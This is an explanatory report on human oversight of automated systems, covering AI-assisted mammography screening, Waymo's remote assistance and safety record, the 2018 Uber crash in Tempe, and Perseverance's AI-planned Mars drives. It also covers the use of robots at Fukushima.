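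The study's figures partly support this objection. In the later period, doctors who had the software's help found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it three months earlier. If the software helps, as randomised trials show, something else probably lowered detection in that period, such as haste or a different mix of patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The study gives good reason to look for deskilling, but it does not establish that the software caused it.

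The MASAI trial provides little evidence about deskilling, because its radiologists kept in practice. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to read with or without software, so they read unaided in about half their sessions. Their cancer detection rate in the control group was about 5 per 1,000, the same as in the programme before the trial. If a clinic uses the software for every scan, its radiologists lose this practice, and the clinic can no longer measure how well they read unaided. Having them read a random share of scans without software would preserve both the practice and the measurement, but would save less time.

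### The cancer with a low score

MASAI's arrangement leaves a gap in oversight when the software gives a low score to a scan that shows a cancer. Only one radiologist then reads the scan, instead of two, and the software adds no marks to it if the score is below 8. That radiologist has already seen the score and knows that cancer is very unlikely. In the group with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 scans for each cancer they found. At 50 scans an hour, that is 100 hours of reading, and people are poor at spotting something so rare.

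Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence the radiologists, hoping that a low score would make them less likely to recall healthy women and a high one less likely to miss a cancer. They saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because false positives did not increase. But a rise in false positives would reveal excessive trust only in high scores. Too much trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers, which show up later as interval cancers.

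The overall interval cancer rate is therefore the most reassuring evidence available, because it shows that the software group as a whole did not end up much worse off, whatever the single readers missed. But a gain among high-scoring scans could mask a loss among low-scoring ones. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same software gave its top score to only 45 per cent of interval cancers. If that held in MASAI, the other 55 per cent, or about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the software group, came from scans that had a single reader. Many would have been invisible to any reader, since only about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier scan.

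A second reader would not have caught all the visible cancers either. In this part of Sweden, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment, so the two are not fully independent. The software's marks do not always help. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers that followed 3D mammograms. The software had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11.

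One response is to have no radiologist read low-risk scans. In MASAI's first 40,000 women, scans with scores of 1 to 7 accounted for 6 of the 244 cancers but 253 of the 617 false positives, although some of those recalls were for symptoms the women had reported. A Spanish trial with 31,301 women tested leaving low-risk scans to the software, and AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that two-thirds of the scans had no human reader. With standard mammograms, the programme found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women but also recalled more women, and a summary of the trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues describes the strategy as "not noninferior" to double reading. Gommers, quoted by ecancer, says that MASAI does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist still read every scan.

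The small number of cancers found in low-scoring scans is weaker evidence for that step than it seems. If radiologists trust a low score too much, they will miss cancers in those scans, which will make the score look reliable. Checking for this requires a comparison with radiologists who read similar scans without seeing a score, which MASAI has the data to make. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that her team is running the same software on the control group's scans, which two radiologists read without it. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original scan. If single readers missed visible cancers with low scores more often than the pairs did, the low scores delayed some women's diagnoses.

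## Driverless taxis and the people who assist them remotely

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that they had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. People still help these cars, but nobody watches them continuously. When the software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote agent and the car waits for the answer.

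Earlier test cars relied on a person in the driver's seat who had to watch the road for hours and react within seconds, which people do badly. Waymo's remote assistance avoids that problem, but it failed once when too many cars needed answers at the same time, and again when an agent gave the wrong answer.

### Watching a clock for two hours

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights for signs of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more and more submarines as a flight went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

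*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the test Mackworth designed. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a circle by one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or in one movement out of a hundred, it skipped a step, and the volunteers had to report each skip.

The volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Those who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered completely. A telephone message urging them to try harder also helped a lot, but telling them to expect more signals at a particular time did not.

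Many later experiments have found the same vigilance decrement, often with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. In many experiments, people can still tell a signal from a non-signal but become less willing to report one as time passes, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. People also catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, which makes a more reliable machine harder to supervise.

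Ordinary drivers have more to do than Mackworth's volunteers because they steer and brake all the time, but they still get tired and distracted, unlike software. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, cites drivers' drowsiness, impairment and lapses of attention to explain why driverless cars could be safer.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

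Waymo publishes its crash figures next to an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
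| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |

A person who drove 12,000 miles a year would need about 22,600 years to cover this distance.

Three serious crashes is a small number to base a percentage on, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With three observed, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, and even the top of that range is at least 85 per cent below the benchmark. The count could rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and lists a case as unknown until it gets the report.

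The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 in the benchmark. In front-to-rear collisions they had 88, compared with 169, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures count every crash regardless of fault, and a car can be hit from behind even when it is driven carefully.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

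Waymo's researchers take police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis run. They keep only the data on passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis use, leave out freeways, and then make three adjustments.

The first is for location. Human crash rates are higher in dense districts, where taxis do much of their driving. If area k accounts for a share s of Waymo's miles, and human drivers there have r crashes per million miles, the benchmark is

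$$\text{benchmark} = \sum_k s_k\, r_k$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. Residents who do a quarter of their driving in the centre average 3 crashes per million miles. If a taxi company does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with a human rate of 5.

The second adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and raises the benchmark for injury crashes to match. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly less safe in those comparisons than they are.

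The third adjustment is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the second rate is the right one to compare with Waymo's.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, used this method on Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They found large reductions in most of the 11 crash types, and none in which Waymo did significantly worse. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and Waymo publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation.

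### What critics can still dispute

*What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) reports that outside experts see an improving safety record, with some caveats. One could object that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars, and that a sober taxi driver in a new car would presumably do better. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody publishes crash and mileage data for taxi drivers or sober drivers alone. That is a fair answer, but a city deciding whether to replace its taxi drivers would want a comparison with them. To match Waymo, those drivers would have to be about 19 times safer than the average driver on serious injuries, and between five and six times safer on all injuries.

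The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It includes no freeway driving and hardly any snow, so it cannot show how the cars compare with human drivers in those conditions.

The best outside check comes from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers reviewed federal crash reports on automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents that were not really crashes. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, and 64 of those crashes involved Waymo cars with no driver.

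Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' in the same places, and their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. IIHS selected the crashes independently, but its injury figure is close to Waymo's own 82 per cent. The cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

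IIHS still had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Harkey concludes that driverless cars are safer on a limited scale, but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. A human supervisor, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat with the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened.

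| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop in time by braking fully |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
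| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software had more than four seconds to work out where the pedestrian was going. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Uber also hadn't given it any way to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had sometimes seen people cross roads this way.

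The software did not brake 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, to avoid violent stops for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. By a rough calculation, braking as hard as the system allowed for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut the car's speed by about 19 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the test equipment. Later tests suggest that with this system on, the car would have avoided the pedestrian or hit her at a much lower speed.

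The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's weak safety management. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely looked at the footage, which would have shown them using their phones. The pedestrian had drugs in her system and was crossing outside a crosswalk, which the NTSB counted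 as a further factor.

NTSB's explanation for the crash is *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. The crash isn't a pure case of vigilance decrement, because the operator hadn't spent half an hour watching carefully. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, and she had been streaming the show throughout. It isn't quite automation bias either, because the machine had not suggested anything.

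Uber went back to two people per car when it resumed testing in December 2018. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and added a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on. The braking may be the most reliable of these measures, since it works even if nobody is paying attention.

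### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with chemical plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they leave a person the parts that are too hard to automate. Bainbridge argued that this makes the person's remaining work harder in several ways.

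Deskilling matters most in an emergency. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the situation requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge thought that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them manually, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing at the moment, as Fitts and his colleagues said of air traffic controllers. Operators in manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel.

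Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, argues that nobody can monitor for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But someone must then notice if the alarm fails. The operator is also supposed to check decisions that the computer makes faster and with more information than a person could, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

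The Tempe crash supports the argument about monitoring but not the one about lost skill. The NTSB found that the operator's experience was not a factor, and nothing suggests that she had lost the ability to brake. Bainbridge's advice on very fast failures fits the crash better. She wrote that the response must be automatic if a failure leaves only a few seconds to act. Uber instead held back the automatic brakes for one second to give a person time to act.

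### When the car asks

Waymo's taxis have no one in the driver's seat, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its remote agents do not watch cars continuously either. The exchange works like this:

1. The car drives itself until its software reaches a situation it cannot settle with enough confidence.
2. The software sends an agent a specific question, such as whether it is safe to go through an intersection with dark traffic lights. The car may wait where it is.
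3. An agent answers. The signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad.
4. The software decides whether to use the answer, and then drives on by itself. The agent never steers.

Deferring to an agent in this way removes much of the vigilance problem, because the agent answers a stream of questions instead of waiting hours for one rare event. The short signal delay matters little when the car is stopped and the agent only gives advice. It would matter more if the agent had to steer, and far more if the machine were on another planet.

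In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. With 70 on duty around the clock, the agents worked a total of 11,760 hours a week, so they could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride. The cars did almost all of the driving without help, but agents could still have answered a short question or two during a typical ride.

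In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate or test self-driving vehicles how often their remote agents step in, and all seven refused to say. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, also states that half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's agents can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. No federal standard sets the qualifications remote agents need or how quickly they must respond.

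Markey's report treats frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than their makers suggest, which is partly right. But the number of requests for help would be a poor measure of safety by itself, because a company could reduce it by making its cars guess more often. A more useful disclosure would also include the agents' error rate and how often cars reject their answers.

Deferral has some of the weaknesses that Bainbridge described. An agent cannot develop a feel for the traffic, because each request can come from a different street or city. The agent can help only if the software detects that it needs help. One agent for every 43 cars is enough only if the cars do not all need help at once.

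### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's public utilities commission that 829 of its taxis spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases, though, the software sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. These requests caused no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., they rose well above their usual volume and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, adding to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back.

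A queue can go from almost no waiting to long waits with only a small rise in demand. Take an invented example with 10 agents, each of whom needs 30 seconds on average to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If requests arrive at random, the standard formula for such queues gives these average waits:

| Requests per minute | Average wait before an agent is free |
|---|---|
| 12 | Less than 1 second |
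| 18 | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 50 seconds |
| 24 | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

At 12 requests a minute, the agents have plenty of spare time. At 19, they can still keep up on average, but any brief flurry takes a long time to clear. Above 20, they can no longer keep up. If λ is the number of requests per minute and C is the number the agents can answer, the backlog after t minutes is about

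$$Q(t) = (\lambda - C)\,t$$

and a new request waits about Q/C minutes. With 24 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 4 a minute. After 10 minutes, 40 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to reach an agent. After 55 minutes, the backlog is 220 and the wait is 11 minutes. Demand has only doubled from its normal level of 12, while the wait has gone from under a second to 11 minutes.

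Real conditions can be worse than this, because waiting cars block traffic, which can lead other cars to stop and request help too. Waymo's cars also all run the same software, so if it requests help at dark traffic lights, many cars will send the same request within minutes of each other during a blackout. Human drivers each decide for themselves when to go, so a blackout cannot create a shortage of people to make that decision.

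Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area, almost two per car, using the California regulator's definition of a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights because it includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved. All these figures come from Waymo.

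Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic lights, which should let it act sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so the software makes more of these decisions and the cars send fewer questions. The second fix seems better because it reduces demand, while the alert only warns that demand is rising. But it applies only to blackouts, and the next surge may come from an earthquake or a mobile network failure.

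Growth will not solve this by itself. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000, which would require about 470 agents on duty at the February 2026 ratio. A larger team copes better with random changes in demand, because busy and quiet streets average out. But it copes no better with an event that affects a whole region, unless agents who normally serve other cities have time to spare.

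### Passing a stopped school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. The public school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

The first known cause was a software change and did not involve remote agents. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the road.

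The release affected all 3,067 cars with this version of the driving system. Waymo found the fault in October, installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November, and filed a formal recall in December. Shared software can spread a fault through a fleet overnight, but it also lets a company correct every car in less than two weeks. It would be impossible to rid 3,000 human drivers of a bad habit that quickly.

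*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that, according to the Austin school district, five incidents took place in November after a software update meant to stop the violations. The district had asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

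On 12 January 2026, a remote agent was part of the failure when an empty Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. At about 7.55 a.m., the bus stopped on the street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

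The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited for an answer, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed, and nobody was hurt.

Five of the six vehicles that broke the law had human drivers, who did it without any advice. Their violations make the car's mistake less remarkable, but they don't excuse the remote assistance arrangement, because the software had correctly stopped before a human's answer led it to break the law. Waymo says its software can reject an agent's advice, but Markey's report reasonably cites this case as a reason to doubt that it reliably does so when the advice is dangerous.

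The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. Markey asks in his report whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely, since the agent was in Michigan, where connections are quick, and the bus had its signals on throughout. The agent may have misread the image, answered in haste or looked at the wrong vehicle.

A wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child. To guard against a wrong "no", the software could keep the car stopped whenever its own cameras detect flashing lights, or require a second agent to confirm the answer. If two agents each made this mistake once in 100 cases, and their errors were independent, both would make it in the same case once in 10,000. Their errors probably would not be fully independent, because both agents would be looking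 at the same images.

The incident would not appear in Waymo's crash statistics, because there was no crash. A fleet can have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still break a law meant to protect children.

### The federal investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened its first investigation of Waymo and school buses in October 2025. In November 2026, it opened another, covering 2,895 cars, to determine whether Waymo's software correction had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said every car had the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is not public, so "most" could mean a handful or dozens.

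Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later violations happened in winter. It also does not show that violations have stopped, because schools close for the summer and police do not issue a citation for every violation.

NTSB said in its account of the January incident that it was still working on the probable cause and intended to issue safety recommendations. Both agencies are also investigating a collision near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo taxi hit her. Waymo says the taxi detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her.

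Waymo has had other recalls in 2026 because its software handled some situations badly. NHTSA describes a fault that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. Until Waymo had a full remedy, it updated its maps and restricted where and when the cars could drive in bad weather. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall in June after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. A remote agent can prevent this kind of mistake only if the software stops the car and requests help before driving in.

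NHTSA has to find out how many of the later school bus violations came from the software alone and how many from a remote agent's answer. Another software update could fix the software's errors in every car within days. Preventing the agents' errors would require better training, better images, or a rule that no agent can send a car past a stopped school bus.

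## Machines on Mars and inside damaged reactors

NASA's Perseverance rover drives across Mars, and Japanese engineers send robots into the wrecked reactors of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Either place would kill an unprotected person, which is a good reason to send a machine but a weaker reason to let it decide where to go or learn how to decide. At Fukushima, people control the robots from a separate room. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for people to steer the rover this way, so it steers itself between points that people have picked, using rules that engineers wrote. In December 2025, a learned model planned the rover's route for the first time, on two drives, and engineers checked its plans before sending them.

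### Remote, autonomous and learned control

A machine under *remote control* carries out commands that a person sends from a distance. An *autonomous* machine picks its own actions for at least part of a job. A *learned* controller uses a method of picking actions that was derived from data. A machine can have one of these properties without the others. A lift, for example, is autonomous but not learned if it picks its next stop using rules that an engineer wrote in full.

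| Machine | Who or what picks the movements | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic camera at Fukushima | Workers, who push it in by hand | No |
| 22-metre arm at Fukushima | Operators, who run movement programs tested in advance | No |
| Perseverance between waypoints | The rover's software | No |
| Perseverance's waypoints on 8 and 10 December 2025 | Claude, with engineers' edits and approval | Yes |

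If a place is dangerous, people can keep their distance and steer a machine remotely. Autonomy is justified only if the link is also too slow or unreliable for remote steering. Machine learning makes sense when nobody can write good enough rules and there is enough data to learn from instead.

### Why nobody steers a rover from Earth

A radio signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are, as Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, explains. Suppose the delay is 20 minutes. A driver on Earth sees a rock 20 minutes late, and the command to stop takes another 20 minutes to arrive. Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour when it drives autonomously, so in that time it covers

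$$93\ \text{m/h} \times \frac{40}{60}\ \text{h} = 62\ \text{metres}$$

The driver could instead move the rover one metre at a time and wait for a picture after each move. A 246-metre drive would then involve almost a week of waiting.

So people plan the whole drive in advance. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built Perseverance and operates it for NASA, describes the usual method in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Specialists called rover planners study pictures of the terrain and data on the rover's condition. They then sketch a route as a chain of *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. The planners can also draw *keep-out zones* around ground the rover must not enter. After they transmit the plan, "once the rover starts driving, it's on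 its own", NASA said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*.

### How the rover gets from one waypoint to the next

Perseverance's own navigation software, AutoNav, works in a loop:

1. A pair of cameras photographs the ground ahead. The software compares the two images to work out distances, and builds a height map.
2. It checks possible paths on this map for rocks, steep slopes and keep-out zones.
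3. It picks a path towards the next waypoint and the rover drives along it.
4. The software tracks features on the ground from one image to the next to measure how far the rover has really moved. This is called *visual odometry*.
5. The loop repeats until the rover arrives, runs out of time or finds no safe path.

Visual odometry matters because wheels can turn without moving the rover. The share of movement lost this way is the slip:

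$$\text{slip} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance the rover moved}}{\text{distance the wheels turned}}$$

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports slip above 94 per cent on sandy slopes at a site called Midtoya. Wheel rotation that would have carried the rover ten metres without slip moved it less than 60 centimetres, and the scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock they wanted to study.

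Engineers wrote all of this software by hand and set its limits, and it does not improve with practice. When the rover landed, for instance, AutoNav could not take it up slopes steeper than 16 degrees. JPL had based that limit on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand.

The limits worked for three years, until the rover reached rougher ground in March 2024 and AutoNav could find no way through. For the next two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could see safe ground (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*). Those 35 drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 for drives with AutoNav. JPL formed a team to loosen the limits and improve the software, and the rover began running the full update in August 2025. A learned driver might have adapted sooner, but it would have needed examples of terrain that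 no rover had crossed.

### Ninety per cent or seventy-five

By 11 December 2025, Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres, and JPL counts more than 90 per cent of that as autonomous. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives 6.2 per cent for Curiosity, the older rover. The difference is partly due to Perseverance's second computer, which has an image-processing chip and lets the rover analyse the ground while moving.

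The 90 per cent figure rests on a generous definition. Verma and colleagues break down the distance up to September 2024:

| What the rover did | Share of distance | Counted as autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped the ground and steered around hazards | 75.1% | Yes |
| Mapped the ground and would stop at a hazard | 0.6% | Yes |
| Mapped the ground but followed the path from Earth regardless | 15.3% | Yes |
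| Followed the path from Earth without mapping | 9.1% | No |

In the third row, the software makes a map but does not use it. The better figure for how much of the driving the rover did based on its own assessment of the ground is about 75 per cent (75.3 per cent in December 2025).

Software that drives 75 per cent of the distance handles less than 75 per cent of the difficulty, because people take over on the worst ground, where drives are short. On easy ground the software does nearly all the driving. On 19 June 2025, the day it drove farthest, the rover covered 411.7 metres, 403 of them in the mode that steers around hazards.

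When AutoNav finds no path, the rover stops and people decide what to do. This is deferral, as with Waymo's cars, but a stopped rover doesn't block traffic, so the planners can take hours to decide. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed a 75-metre stretch so bland that visual odometry had nothing to track. Visual odometry failed 34 times there, 42 per cent of all its failures on the mission, and the first two drives ended early. For the third, planners switched off the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres, and the rover got through. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving.

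The planners also make mistakes. Earlier that autumn they had expected an easy climb up a hill called Summerland Trail, which was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. But the soil was so loose that the rover slipped and many drives stopped early. The planners eventually got it up a rockier side of the hill, partly by driving backwards and across the slope.

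### Two routes planned by Claude

On 8 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater, and on 10 December it drove another 246. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that takes in images as well as text, supplied the waypoints for both drives.

Claude's main inputs were pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and data on the slope of the ground. It used these to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then plotted a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving rovers. Claude worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where it built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that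 JPL developed for earlier rovers.

The engineers then ran the commands through a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. JPL and Anthropic agree on this, but their accounts differ on other points.

| | JPL's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The same ones human planners rely on | Overhead images, without the ground-level ones |
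| Human part in the route | Created "without the input of human route planners" | Minor changes after review |
| Saving in planning time | No figure | Engineers estimate half |

The statements in the second row don't quite contradict each other, since Claude could have drafted the route alone and engineers could have edited it afterwards. According to Anthropic, photographs from the ground gave the engineers a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and they divided the route there more finely than Claude had. This account is also hard to reconcile with JPL's statement about the images, but it is more specific, and a company has little reason to invent a gap in the information its own product had.

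The claim about planning time is weaker. It is an estimate by JPL's engineers, reported by Anthropic, which sells Claude. Neither organisation has published how many hours a plan normally takes or how long these two took, including the time engineers spent preparing material and reviewing the result. The saving, if it is real, would help a team that has lost many of its staff. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, or 53 per cent, left the team that operates the rover's mobility, arm and sampling systems between September 2024 and December 2025, and that JPL replaced only 40 per cent of them.

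Two completed drives are also weak evidence of how good the waypoints were. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover's software comparing several paths from moment to moment on 10 December. If Claude's waypoints had led slightly too close to a boulder, AutoNav could have corrected the course. The distances weren't unusual either, since Perseverance had driven more than 219 metres in a day 37 times by August 2025. A more informative test would be to have Claude and a human planner separately plan the same twenty drives, and to count how often reviewers had to change each one's plans.

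JPL presented the drives as a demonstration, and neither organisation seems to have announced a third in 2026. Maimone and colleagues report a separate advance that year. On 2 February, after driving 159 metres, the rover corrected its estimate of its position by matching its own pictures to a map made from orbit, without Claude's involvement. Errors in that estimate grow as a rover drives, so correcting them should eventually allow drives of a kilometre or more from a single plan. The processor that does the matching has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation until two answers agree to within about ten centimetres. That day the first attempt failed, and the next two gave identical answers.

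### The melted fuel at Fukushima

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, the fuel in three of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors melted. About 880 tonnes of *debris*, a mixture of fuel and metal, remain inside. AFP's *Snake-like robot unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026) calls removing this debris the most daunting part of a clean-up that will take decades.

*Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026), by the site's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), shows why people cannot do the work directly. Inside Unit 2's containment vessel, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, radiation is about 7 gray an hour in one area and 15 to 70 in another. The gray measures the radiation energy a body absorbs. A dose of 4 to 5 gray in a short time kills about half of untreated people, and a worker would reach it in about 40 minutes at the lowest level and about 4 minutes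 at the highest.

Outside the vessel, people can work for limited periods. In April 2026, workers on the second floor of the reactor building pushed a fibre-optic camera through an old instrument pipe into the reactor. Nobody had seen inside it since the accident. The radiation level where they stood was about 4 millisieverts an hour. Japanese rules allow nuclear workers an average of 20 millisieverts a year, a dose they would receive in about five hours at that spot. The camera had no motors and could not turn, but it brought back pictures and the first radiation readings from inside.

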